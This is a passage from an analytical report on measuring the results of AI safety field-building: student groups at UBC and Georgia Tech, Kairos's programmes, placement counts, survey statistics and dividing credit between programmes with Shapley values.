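so ending the course after five weeks would have raised attendance at the last session by 17 points. To check whether the new format holds people's interest better, the organisers would have to compare its fifth week with the fifth week of the older courses.

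The programme's page now advertises a different course, a nine-week Better Futures Fellowship on how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. Participants spend five weeks on discussion and four on project work, and each must publish something. The page lists 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of the organisers' earlier AI safety courses, but gives no completion figures.

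## British Columbia and Georgia Tech: high attendance, few careers, and a year of placements

The Harvard, MIT and German organisers counted how many people kept coming, but did not publish how many later worked in AI safety. Two other student groups published such counts. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Vancouver, the founders knew of about seven former participants working in the field after the group's first year, and one founder had expected more. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, in Atlanta, organisers counted more than 15 members who found roles in 2025–26, and they wrote up their advice for other groups. Yet seven is about 14% of the people who took part in UBC's programmes, a larger share than at Georgia Tech, where 15 is about 9% of the people the group accepted onto its courses.

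### What UBC's founders hoped for

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how Lucy and Josh set up the UBC group in 2024, just before their final year as undergraduates. They prepared through a training programme for organisers, now called Pathfinder, which the non-profit Kairos runs. They wrote down four goals before term began.

| Goal written before the year | What the founders reported afterwards |
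|---|---|
| Get one to three students really excited about AI safety and form a core group | A leadership team of 12, and about 50 people in the group's programmes |
| Have high-quality conversations about AI safety every week | Several weekly programmes |
| Be visible enough for people already interested to gather | Over 150 people on the group's Slack (its online chat), and three social events with 30 to 50 or more people each |
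| Within two years, have at least four people working on AI safety because of the group, and at least 15 taking the idea more seriously | About seven former participants working in AI safety, and no count of people taking it more seriously |

The founders easily beat their first goal, but it is harder to judge whether they met the fourth. Seven people is more than the target of four, but the goal covered only people who were in the field because of the group, and the founders guess that it played a causal role in "at least some" of the seven cases. At a dance class, Lucy talked about AI with someone who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places at MATS and on a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. If he is one of the seven, the group may have had little effect on his career. Lucy and Josh also concede that they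 never defined "really excited" or "working on AI safety", which made success hard to measure.

The group's introductory course drew 58 applications in its first term, and the founders accepted 32 people into four discussion groups. Each group met for two hours a week, with dinner, an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. Josh thought the group retained people better than most, and suspected this was because of the free meals, which few UBC clubs offer. But only one participant from the first term wanted to lead a discussion group in the second.

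A more advanced course in the second term also had little dropout. Fifteen people spent four hours every Thursday evening on the programming exercises from ARENA, a training course for AI safety research engineers. The doctoral student who taught it attributed the retention to luck and food, and he let people come late or leave early. After seven weeks the class was halfway through the opening chapter. He believed other university groups, which met for eight hours a week, typically got halfway through the next chapter. An organiser who tracked only attendance would have rated the UBC course above courses that covered much more material.

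### Twenty-two answers, then sixteen

In the first term, participants in the introductory course anonymously rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | After session 1 | After session 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

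The mean rose by 0.28 points, and the median stayed at 3.5. On a scale of whole numbers, that median almost certainly means the two middle answers were 3 and 4, so half of the respondents agreed with the sentence each time (11 people at the start and eight at the end).

The mean could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The 22 answers from the first session add up to 75 points, and the 16 from the last add up to 59. If the 16 people at the end had given the same answers in the first session, the six who were missing would have accounted for the other 16 points, an average of 2.7. The departure of six fairly unenthusiastic people would then explain the whole rise. This is the main weakness of surveying only those who stay, since they were probably keener from the beginning.

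Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect on career plans but probably not a big one. The survey is too small to support even the second half of that. The uncertainty in the difference between the two means is roughly

standard error = s × √(1/22 + 1/16)

where s is the standard deviation of individual answers. The founders did not publish s, but 1.1 would be typical for a five-point scale. That gives a standard error of 0.36 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to +1.0. At the top of that range, the average participant would have moved a whole step towards an AI safety career, which most organisers would consider a triumph. Josh has better evidence in what he saw as a facilitator, since he did not get the impression that people were changing their plans.

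Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) used the same design in a much larger survey of schoolchildren, *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*. They collected 205 usable forms before a one-day workshop on AI and 163 after it. The forms were anonymous, so the researchers could not match them, and they warn readers to treat the results as differences between two samples, not as changes within a student. Pupils rated their knowledge of AI much higher afterwards (effect size r = 0.445). Interest in an AI career rose less (r = 0.189), and the researchers doubted that a single day would change long-term career plans much.

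Their effect size makes it possible to ask what UBC's survey could have detected. Bergh and colleagues calculated r as z/√N, where z is the test statistic and N the number of answers. With UBC's 38 answers, an effect of 0.189 would give

z = 0.189 × √38 ≈ 1.2

which is well short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. A shift as large as the one in Australia could have happened at UBC and still looked like noise.

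UBC's organisers could fix much of this while keeping the forms anonymous. Participants could put a private code on both forms, such as the last two digits of a phone number and a parent's initials. The organisers could then match the forms and compare each of 16 people's first and second answers. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error would fall from about 0.7 to 0.45 points, and dropouts could no longer shift the average. The organisers should also hand out the first form before the first session. UBC's participants filled it in afterwards, so the baseline already included any effect of that session.

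The wording of the sentence probably lowered the scores too. The founders had launched the group with a broad idea of AI safety that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and most members cared mainly about those problems. Someone who planned a career fighting deepfakes could reasonably disagree that they intended to work on global catastrophic risks. The survey at least didn't rely on memory, unlike the Cambridge organisers' survey of summer 2021.

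### Why more students did not change course

Josh had started the group partly because he believed students put so little thought into choosing a career that strong arguments about AI risk might be enough to redirect many of them. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and he was confused that participants heard the arguments and carried on as before.

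Lucy and Josh offer several explanations. Paid jobs in AI safety are few and competitive, so members may not think they could get one. Unlike Harvard and Berkeley, UBC has no well-known alumni in the field. Its faculty have little interest in the subject, and Vancouver has no significant AI safety organisation. Some students worry about money or have families who expect something more secure. Others may not be convinced enough to spend months learning unpaid while they apply for jobs, and the founders think it often takes months or years to fully internalise the arguments.

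Georgia Tech's experience suggests that a lack of faculty interest wasn't the main obstacle. Its organisers also complained that no professors were actively interested, and they were still short of faculty in the field in 2026, when they reported their placements. But their group started in 2022, so by then it had former members in good jobs, and people had had years to be persuaded. That fits the explanations about role models and slow persuasion. It fits equally well with the possibility that UBC's founders may have counted too early, since several other UBC members were already applying for entry-level roles, internships and training programmes.

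The group also struggled to get participants to do projects. The founders first offered an optional project during the mid-term reading break. A few people expressed interest, but nobody did one. They then held a small hackathon without mentors in the week before final exams, and two people came. Josh thought they should have made the project compulsory and told participants so at the start. The students who took over the group plan to add a compulsory project to every programme. They also plan to hold monthly dinners with people who work on AI safety in Vancouver and to list the skills needed for research programmes.

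### A hackathon as a way in

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had far more success with a hackathon, partly because it joined one that students were attending anyway. In autumn 2024 it ran a safety track at AI ATL, the university's biggest AI hackathon. Teams in the track designed tests of AI models' capabilities and safety. Yixiong, a co-director of the group, reported that about 350 people attended and submitted 104 projects. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track.

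Yixiong and Parv also report in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that about half of those who submitted went on to take the group's introductory course or become engaged members. That is roughly 25 people, or 7% of everyone at the hackathon.

Half is a very high conversion rate for a first contact, and the prizes contributed to it. The two winning teams got $400 and $200, and each member won a guaranteed place on the next introductory course. At about three people to a team, that could account for six of the 25. The 50 people also varied in how seriously they took part. Teams could enter one project in as many tracks as they liked, and Yixiong judged only six of the 16 projects solid and relevant. He estimated that about 20 people engaged with the subject in any depth, so if 25 later joined, some of them had submitted little more than a speculative entry.

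The organisers cannot know how many of the 25 would have joined anyway, because students who pick a safety track from a list of company-sponsored challenges may already be the sort who apply for an AI safety course. Yixiong recommends emailing participants about the track before the hackathon starts, which suggests a way to find out. If organisers emailed a random half of them and later checked everyone's name against the course's applications, any difference between the halves would be the effect of the invitation.

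The introductory course had over 160 applications in 2024–25. The organisers ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, so it took between 96 and 128 people. They describe it as "high recall and low precision", two terms from the testing of search engines and classifiers. By their estimate, over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course, which is the recall. Fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members, which is the precision. The two are linked:

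precision = recall × engaged members / course participants

With 22 engaged members and 112 participants, for example, a recall of 90% gives a precision of 18%. Although most engaged members had taken the course, most people who took it did not stay involved. A group that advertised only its recall would make the course sound like a nearly certain route to involvement.

Interest in research was just as easy to overestimate. Over 30 students responded to the organisers' call for researchers in April 2025, and by the summer there were six projects. The organisers don't say how many people saw the call, so the response rate is unknown, and replying to an email takes little effort. In their retrospective a year later, Khire and colleagues describe six projects for which organisers had supplied ideas, formed teams and acted as mentors. They expected two of these to produce something publishable,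 but both were well behind schedule. Participants blamed a lack of time, and the organisers admitted that the arrangement made it easy to sign up and then slack off.

The group's own ARENA study groups followed a similar pattern. Eight people had joined by the end of the first spring, and most planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. The organisers later closed the programme because only two of its roughly 40 participants were still working with the group.

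### Fifteen placements out of how many?

Khire and colleagues report that more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time roles in 2025–26. The destinations they list include research fellowships such as MATS and Astra, the AI testing organisation METR, policy institutes, grants, Georgia's House of Representatives and an alignment team at Meta. They also list many places on SPAR, which matches people with mentors for part-time research. SPAR is hardly a paid fellowship or a full-time role, so the count may not include those places. The organisers do not say how many of these members have permanent jobs and how many have fellowships that last a few months.

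They give no denominator either, but they do publish enough to work out several.

| Possible denominator, 2025–26 | People | 15 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the introductory courses | 359 | 4% |
| Accepted onto them | About 169 | 9% |
| Still in a discussion group at the end | About 100 | 15% |
| Active members | 50 to 100 | 15% to 30% |

The third row is an estimate based on the organisers' report that discussion groups ended at about 85% of their starting size in the policy course and 50% in the technical one. It assumes that everyone accepted turned up at the start. Some people may have applied in both semesters.

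None of these shares is a true conversion rate, because some of the 15 probably came from outside that year's courses. Parv, who had co-written the previous year's retrospective, is one of the group's three featured success stories. He became an organiser within about a week of dinner with Yixiong, later completed the Astra fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR. He has two entries on the list of destinations, so counting entries instead of people would give too high a total.

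Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student in computer science, appears to be another. The retrospective traces his progress to a conversation with Parv and Yixiong about his research, which grew into a longer exchange and was followed by a place at MATS. Matlin told Georgia Tech's news service in April 2026 that he had pulled together research through the group's course that helped him apply. Both accounts may be right, but Matlin was already a trained researcher. He also gave a good deal to the group, which he calls "a third lab" and from which he recruits undergraduates for his own projects.

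As at BlueDot, selecting people who are already close to a job can raise placements by itself. In 2025 Yixiong and Parv announced that they would put less effort into training new undergraduates and more into graduate students. They thought a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only needed to redirect their research. That autumn the group accepted 27% of undergraduates who applied to the technical course and 48% of everyone else. Across the whole year, about 41% of those accepted were undergraduates and 16% were not students.

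We can't tell from UBC's count of seven which group did better, because its founders counted people "actively working in AI safety" and may have included some who only came to events. Their 14% is in the same range as Georgia Tech's figures, though. The two groups' reports read differently largely because Josh compared his total with the number he thought the arguments warranted, while the Georgia Tech organisers compared theirs with their results from earlier years.

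### How much a small count moves by itself

The Georgia Tech organisers call 2025–26 an outlier year, and any group this size will have some. If many people each have a small, independent chance of finding a role, the yearly number of placements follows a Poisson distribution. When a group can expect λ placements a year on average, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of five placements a year, the formula gives between two and nine in 93% of years. One year in 25 would have one placement or none, and one in 31 would have ten or more. A group could go from two placements to nine and then back to three by chance, with the same organisers and syllabus and equally able students. Changes of that size could easily be mistaken for changes in the group's performance.

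By the formula, a group that averages five placements a year would reach 15 or more about once in 4,400 years, which is too rare to be ordinary luck. But a group that averages ten would do so about one year in 12. Given only a single count of 15, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from eight to 25 a year. The organisers published no placement total for 2024–25, so there is no earlier figure to narrow that range.

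The formula also understates the role of luck, because placements in a student group are not independent. Friends apply together, one mentor writes several references, and a member who gets into a fellowship tells the others how the interview went. If placements always came in pairs, a group averaging five a year would get 15 or more about once in 235 years instead of once in 4,400. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases.

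Published placement counts may also overstate a typical year, because groups have more reason to publish after a good one. If eight groups each average ten placements a year, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will have 15 or more in a given year. Georgia Tech's organisers deserve some credit here, since they had also written a long account of the previous year, when they had much less success to report.

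The gap between the two universities could also be luck. If both groups had the same underlying average, 22 placements would split 15 to seven or more unevenly about 13% of the time. The field was growing too, and a year with more fellowships available would raise every group's count.

### Picking people early

Khire and colleagues' main advice from their year is to look for talented people during the introductory course and spend experienced organisers' time on them. They suggest recommending these people for projects, sending them to workshops and telling them they would make good organisers. They look for impressive achievements in someone's own field, clear thinking, reliability, and a readiness to change plans when the evidence changes. They also say one-to-one conversations are probably the most underused tool groups have.

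The case for concentrating time on fewer people rests mostly on the number of one-to-ones available. The group's leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, or about 120 over 30 teaching weeks, which is fewer than one for each of the 169 people accepted. The same 120 conversations would give 15 people eight each, and the organisers believe that people need frequent contact before they consider changing career.

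It's unclear whether organisers can tell who the 15 are early on. Their evidence is that almost everyone in the group who completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to work in AI safety for a long time, expressed interest early. To use early interest as a guide, organisers also need to know how many keen newcomers drifted away. If 14 of 15 successful members had been keen at the start, but so had 70 others who drifted away, a keen newcomer would have a one-in-six chance of success. Early interest would still be useful to know about, but it would predict success much less reliably than "almost everyone" suggests.

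The organisers' attention also affects how well their chosen students do. A student who gets eight conversations, a workshop and an introduction to a mentor will do better than an equally able student who gets none, so the organisers will seem to have chosen well. They partly acknowledge this when they write that raising people's ambitions is often a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is a good reason to encourage people, as they intend, but it also makes the success of chosen members poor evidence that the organisers can spot talent. Some of the most impressive newcomers would also have entered the field without help, and an hour with them may change less than an hour with someone undecided.

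Programmes with far more data have found it hard to spot promising applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) compared what applicants to the MATS programme had submitted with how mentors later rated their work. Across three rounds, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. Yale's effective altruism group compared interview scores for its introductory course with later involvement over four rounds, and found correlations between −0.23 and 0.10. It made the comparison after noticing that some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged.

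Both comparisons cover only admitted people, who had mostly done well in selection. Because they vary less than the full pool of applicants, the scores look less useful than they might be for turning away clearly unsuitable applicants. Georgia Tech's organisers also watch people for six weeks, which gives them more evidence than a form or an interview. They now give would-be organisers a two-week trial, which shows who replies promptly and finishes tasks. But familiarity introduces its own bias. *MATS fellow selection* found that mentors' ratings of supposedly separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that a good overall impression influenced the individual ratings.

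The organisers describe selection as noisy and say they missed several great applicants in the autumn because they had too few places. They recommend running more courses where there are promising applicants to fill them. In the spring they accepted 77% of applications, up from 33%. This is consistent with their other advice if the course stays open to most people and only the extra attention is limited.

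The organisers could test that part with little effort. Halfway through a course, they would list the 30 people they consider most promising and randomly pick 15 for regular one-to-ones. A year later, comparing the success of all 30 with that of everyone else would indicate how well the organisers judge people, and comparing the two halves would measure what the conversations add. Some organisers would dislike leaving a promising student to chance, but they already cannot talk to everyone. The small sample would be a bigger obstacle. Even if the conversations doubled a person's chance of a placement from 20% to 40%, one group would expect six placements among the 15 who had them and three among the other 15. Luck alone could easily produce that gap, so several groups would have to run the same test and pool their results.

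## Kairos: counting results across a hundred student organisers

No single student group has enough members for such a test, but Kairos supports organisers at dozens of universities and could pool their results. So far it has mostly counted the organisers themselves. In 2026 it also reported that around 80 people had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. Kairos has not published how many of the 80 came through its work with student groups, so the figure is weak evidence of what those groups achieve.

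### What organisers get, and how many there are

Kairos began inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which mentors students who run effective altruism groups. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reports that the team also tried mentoring AI safety organisers because they asked for it. The team hired Agustín Covarrubias to lead this work, and in August 2024 he and Neav Topaz left to form Kairos. At the programme's launch, Kairos (2024) wrote that organisers got a mentor for three weeks to help them set a strategy and plan the semester, and that most kept the mentor until the semester ended.

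Kairos added funding to its programme in July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most AI safety groups on to Kairos. The combined programme became the Pathfinder Fellowship. Kairos gives each group $500 to start with, then funds a budget that the organisers draft with their mentors. Some graduate students also get a stipend for their time. Fellows can attend workshops, talk to other organisers on Slack and use a library of dozens of articles on running a group. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without the mentoring.

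| Period | Organisers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos's starting figure | 15 a semester | – |
| Autumn 2024, the first round after leaving CEA | 35 | 31 groups |
| Autumn 2025 | 65 | 51 universities in 11 countries |
| 2026 | Over 100 | – |

In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos (2026) describes this as growth from 15 organisers to over 100. The 15 probably refers to the trial inside CEA, since the first independent round already had 35. The number has roughly tripled since that round. Some of the 65 fellows Kairos listed for autumn 2025 may also have been running groups with Open Philanthropy funding before the merger, so they would be new to Pathfinder but not to organising.

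The number of groups is harder to track. Kairos credits Pathfinder with helping the worldwide network grow from a few dozen groups to "nearly 100" in all three of its job notices from autumn 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Either the network stopped growing while Pathfinder took on many more organisers, or Kairos reused the sentence. There is plenty of room for more groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds to find students who could start them, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

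### How Kairos found the 80

Kairos calls its 2026 count a "shallow retrospective". It reviewed its past programme data, had an AI agent search for people who now had full-time AI safety roles, then checked each person by hand. It counted only those at AI safety or policy organisations that it considered mission-aligned, which it describes as a relatively high bar.

Kairos also calls the estimate conservative, and the method supports that. Staff checked only the people the agent had found, so they could remove anyone wrongly included but would not have noticed anyone it had missed. They could estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of the people the agent had not picked out. Suppose the agent had found 100 likely people out of 1,200. If staff then looked up 100 of the other 1,100 and found two in qualifying jobs, the agent had probably missed about 22.

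The definition may leave out doctoral students and people doing independent research on a grant, whom BlueDot could have counted in its 2022 cohort. Kairos has not listed the employers it counted. One reader of the funding announcement asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trained didn't help AI companies move faster. A list would at least show how many of the 80 work at such companies. It would also show whether Kairos counts its own employees, since at least one former director of a student group now works at Kairos.

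Kairos gives no denominator either. *Head of Groups* (2026), a Kairos job notice from September, gives the total number of people trained as over 1,200, which would make the 80 about 7%. A year earlier Kairos had put the total at over 600, so about half of the 1,200 joined within the past year and had little time to find a job. If all 80 came from the earlier 600, the rate would be 13%. The past data may also include people who took part before Kairos ran the programmes. SPAR was on its fifth round when Kairos adopted it, and Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project workshops only in 2026.

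### What Kairos claims as its own work

Kairos says it was the "primary mediator" of the journey into AI safety for a very large fraction of the 80. In a more careful footnote, it says it is hard to be sure what these people would have done otherwise, but still attributes a large fraction of the outcomes mainly to its own efforts. Its reasons are that its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had been through no other organisation's programmes, and it surveys participants before and after.

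If someone took part only in Kairos's programmes, no other programme can count the same career, which avoids one kind of double counting. But that person might have found a job without any programme, and Kairos's records may miss a reading group they attended before applying. The claim to reach people early fits student groups much better than SPAR, which received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. Anyone selected from that pool probably has useful skills already. The surveys could be the best evidence of the three, but Kairos has not published their results and has no comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* also found no comparison group at MATS, one of the most open programmes it audited.

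Kairos also believes its most promising participants now start having an impact five to nine months after taking part, rather than the one to three years it estimated earlier. It bases this on roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows and the top 10% of SPAR participants. In autumn 2025 that would have been about 20 of the 65 fellows and 31 of the 309 SPAR participants, or about one in seven people across the two programmes.

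The change may be real, since Kairos reports that more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work on AI safety, and attributes this mostly to a stronger sense of urgency. But most participants in a fast-growing programme are recent, so the career moves recorded so far will tend to be quick ones. If half of the people who eventually enter the field take six months and the other half take two years, a check after one year will find only the first half. Kairos could avoid this by comparing rounds at the same age, for example by the share of participants who had a full-time role nine months after each round ended.

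### Why the split matters

Most people in Kairos's programmes are not student organisers. In late 2025, Kairos's home page, *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, reported over 120 organisers supported through Pathfinder and over 800 people through SPAR. The table uses those totals to show what different splits of the 80 would imply, assuming that nobody took part in both programmes and that none of the 80 came through Kairos's other programmes.

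| Pathfinder organisers among the 80 | Share of 120 organisers | SPAR participants among the 80 | Share of 800 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 70 | 9% |
| 20 | 17% | 60 | 8% |
| 40 | 33% | 40 | 5% |

If ten of the 80 were organisers, Pathfinder would look no better than SPAR at getting participants into jobs. If 40 were, it would look more than six times as effective. All three rows fit what Kairos has published, so a university group can't use the 80 as evidence that organising leads to a career in the field.

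Even the correct split would leave out part of the groups' effect. Georgia Tech's organisers list many places on SPAR among their members' successes. If one of those members later found a full-time job, Kairos would have a record of them as a SPAR participant, but not as a member of the student group unless someone had asked. Kairos could ask all SPAR applicants which student group they attended, if any, and publish the answers for those who later entered the field.

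### Organisers and the people they reach

Pathfinder can affect careers by helping the organisers themselves and by helping them run groups that change what other students do. Organisers are much easier to count than those other students, because each organiser applies by name, talks regularly to a mentor and has a budget. Many groups have no legal status of their own, so Kairos pays their expenses through a partner organisation, on a card with a spending limit. Kairos could therefore know what a group spent on food for an event without knowing who attended.

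Members sign up with their local group, which may keep its records in a spreadsheet that is lost when the organiser graduates. Some groups, such as the one at the University of British Columbia (UBC), survey members anonymously, so nobody can connect the answers to later careers. Kairos's old home page gave totals for organisers and for groups Kairos had helped to start, but not for members.

An organiser's own career can still be the main result of a group. Someone who spends a year choosing readings, leading discussions and meeting researchers learns more than someone who attends seven dinners. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, many of the mentors have worked at organisations such as METR and MATS, and they give fellows career advice. In September 2026 Kairos was also hiring for a role that included helping top organisers move into full-time AI safety work. Parv, who organised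 the Georgia Tech group, went on to become METR's chief of staff.

But there are far more group members than organisers. In autumn 2025 Pathfinder had about 1.3 fellows per university, so 100 organisers would run about 78 groups. If each group took 30 newcomers a semester, roughly UBC's intake in its first term, they would reach about 2,340 people. If 20 of the 100 organisers later worked in the field, one semester's newcomers would match that number if only 0.9% of them did the same. UBC's founders knew of about 14% who had, and Georgia Tech's placements came to about 9% of the people it accepted, though those counts may include organisers and people who would have entered the field anyway. Most of Pathfinder's effect could easily be among people Kairos has never heard of.

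Crediting Kairos with those careers also requires knowing how much worse the groups would have done without it. João, an organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, thinks his group would not have existed without the programme, and that if it had, it would have had about a fifth of the impact. By his estimate, Kairos is responsible for at least 80% of what the group achieved. Kairos chose this testimonial for its website, and an established group at Oxford or Harvard would presumably give a much lower figure.

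The two kinds of result can also conflict. When an organiser leaves university early for a job at an AI safety organisation, Kairos can add one person to its count. If nobody takes over and next semester's course doesn't run, 30 other students miss their introduction to the subject, and that loss isn't recorded. The CEA Groups Team found that incomplete handovers regularly hinder university groups, and it paid a contractor to study the problem.

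The Seeding Initiative cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. This is a good reason to take the groups' members seriously, but the survey covered only people who had ended up in the field, so it can't show what share of group members do. Many respondents were probably thinking of effective altruism groups, since several of the best-known AI safety groups started only in 2022.

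### A test with effective altruism groups

CEA has published one early result about the people its organisers reach. From July 2024, CEA (2024) gave extra support to 15 organisers at ten prominent universities, eight in the United States plus Oxford and Cambridge. Mentoring began in the summer, and a retreat in August helped organisers plan the semester. CEA reported that the groups' introductory programmes received an average of 32 applications each that autumn, up from 14 a year earlier.

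This is a useful early measure because it comes from application forms and is available within weeks. It suggests that the groups became better at recruiting, but it doesn't measure how many applicants attended, finished or changed their plans. It also doesn't show that the support caused the rise. CEA could have checked whether applications also rose at the 66 groups in its ordinary mentoring programme that autumn.

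CEA also acknowledged that its figures for the earlier year were incomplete. Two groups went from no applications in 2023 to what it called meaningful engagement. If the average of 14 covers all ten groups, the other eight averaged 17.5 applications. If the two zeros were gaps in the records and those groups had matched the other eight, the rise would be 83% instead of 129%.

CEA's goals for 2026–27 included at least 50 students per group completing the programme and at least eight becoming highly engaged each year. In the German summer cohort, 46% of applicants completed the course. At that rate, two semesters with 32 applications each would produce about 29 graduates, a little over half the target of 50. CEA said it was still collecting other data, but it does not appear to have published a fuller evaluation since.

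### Fifty million dollars and a shared database

Kairos's budget has grown much faster than its published evidence. In 2026 it raised $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It had three staff in January and 12 when it announced the grant, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year. It has $9.5 million for student groups over two years, or about $47,500 a year for each of 100 groups. If the $9.5 million brought 95 additional people into the field, the cost would be $100,000 per person.

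One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was spreading itself thin and overestimating how clear its criteria for success were. The worry about criteria is reasonable for Pathfinder, because Kairos could call the programme a success for supporting more organisers, starting more groups, placing organisers in jobs or changing members' careers, and it has set no public target for any of these.

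Better records may come from Talent Commons, a database that Kairos is building so that organisations can share information about participants and job applicants who consent. Organisations now share this information through informal referrals and spreadsheets in a dozen formats, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. MATS, Constellation (a research centre) and Kairos's own programmes are working on an early pilot. People will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it or leave at any time. The database is mainly for recruitment, but Kairos also hopes to use it to track the impact of programmes. The duties listed in Kairos's job notice, *Head of Talent Operations*, include tracking placements.

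Such a database should require consent, but this could inflate placement rates, as it does in a careers survey, because people looking for AI safety jobs have more reason to join than people who have lost interest. Programmes could prevent this by also reporting the total number of people who finished, including those who declined to join, without naming them.

Student groups would need to do the same for their members. If Talent Commons covers only fellowships and hiring rounds, it will include a student who goes from a reading group to SPAR, but not members of the same group who never applied for anything else.

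## One career, several programmes and several years

Shared records would also show how often several programmes count the same career. Suppose a student called Nadia joins her university's AI safety group in 2022, takes an online course in 2023, does a part-time research programme in 2024 and a full-time fellowship in 2025, and starts a job at an AI safety organisation in March 2026. All four programmes can truthfully report one placement each, so adding up their reports would give four placements for one hire.

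Double counting also makes each placement look cheaper than it was. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines a life that four parties can save only by acting together, at a cost of $5,000 each. Each party can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000. Similarly, if Nadia's four programmes had each spent $5,000 on her, each would have reported a $5,000 placement, but a funder who supported all four would have paid $20,000 for it.

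Real careers can look much like Nadia's. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes several in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading group, met the head of Redwood Research at one of its retreats, did MATS, and now works at Redwood. He thinks the student group, the conversation at the retreat and the chance to intern at Redwood each probably made the difference. People don't always take the programmes in the expected order. One respondent to a survey of MATS alumni had joined AI Safety Camp, another research programme, after MATS and had just finished an introductory fellowship.

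### How often fellowships share people

In 2025–26 Christopher Clay compiled the field's largest dataset of fellowship alumni, which he shares on request. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* analyses 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so about 13 had done both, for a total of at least three fellowships each. If all 647 had found jobs and every programme had counted them, the programmes would have reported at least 799 placements in total.

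Clay was surprised that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, and thought this was inefficient. But one reader compared a fellowship to three months of funding and mentoring for a career change, and pointed out that some people need six months. Another reported that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, so even one programme's figures can include the same person twice.

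The figures for individual fellowships are less reliable. Clay found nine direct moves between GovAI and IAPS, a policy institute, but his table shows only four of IAPS's 12 alumni as having done another fellowship. He may have listed some people under only one of the fellowships they did.

The dataset leaves out most introductory courses and student groups, so it greatly understates how often programmes share people. Clay used LinkedIn, where he thinks people are much less likely to mention junior programmes. Nadia's profile might list her fellowship and her research programme but not the group or the course. Clay estimates that he found between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 MATS alumni, while the programme claimed 446.

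### Dividing the credit for one hire

An attribution rule divides credit for one outcome among the programmes a person went through. Organisers could give all the credit for Nadia's job to the first programme (the student group), all of it to the last (the fellowship), or a quarter to each of the four. Applying these rules requires only a list of what she did, and the credit always adds up to one hire. But the rules ignore how much each programme helped, so equal shares would give an evening seminar as much credit as three months of full-time research.

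Another rule credits each programme with how much Nadia's chance of entering the field would fall if only that programme disappeared. This comes closer to what a funder wants to know, but the credits may not add up to the total. An invented example with two programmes shows why.

| What a student did | Chance of entering the field |
|---|---|
| Neither the group nor the course | 5% |
| The group only | 10% |
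| The course only | 8% |
| Both | 20% |

Together, the two programmes raise the chance by 15 points, from 5% to 20%. Removing the group lowers it by 12 points (20 − 8) and removing the course lowers it by 10 (20 − 10), which adds up to 22. The group alone adds five points and the course alone adds three. The other seven appear only when a student does both, so crediting each programme with the points lost by removing it counts those seven twice.

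The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the 15 points without counting any of them twice. It takes every order in which the programmes could be added, works out how much each one contributes when it arrives, and averages the results. With two programmes there are only two orders:

group = ½ × [(10 − 5) + (20 − 8)] = 8.5 points

course = ½ × [(8 − 5) + (20 − 10)] = 6.5 points

Each programme gets what it adds alone plus half of the seven shared points. These orders are used only in the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on which programme a student actually did first.

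Suppose 100 students do the group and then the course. Twenty enter the field, five of whom would have done so anyway.

| Rule | Credit to the group | Credit to the course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each programme counts every hire | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All to the first programme | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All to the last programme | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| What removing one would lose | 12 | 10 | 22 |
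| Shapley value | 8.5 | 6.5 | 15 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 15 extra hires. Dividing all 20 hires between the programmes avoids double counting but still credits them with the five people who would have been hired without either.

The removal rule can also give too little credit. If the group and the course covered much the same readings, doing both might raise the chance only to 11%. Together the two programmes would add six points, but removing the group would lower the chance by three points and removing the course by one, so the rule would credit them with only four in total. Sempere gives the invention of calculus as an extreme case. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, so it would still have been invented without one of them, and the rule gives neither man any credit.

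### Which rule a funder should use

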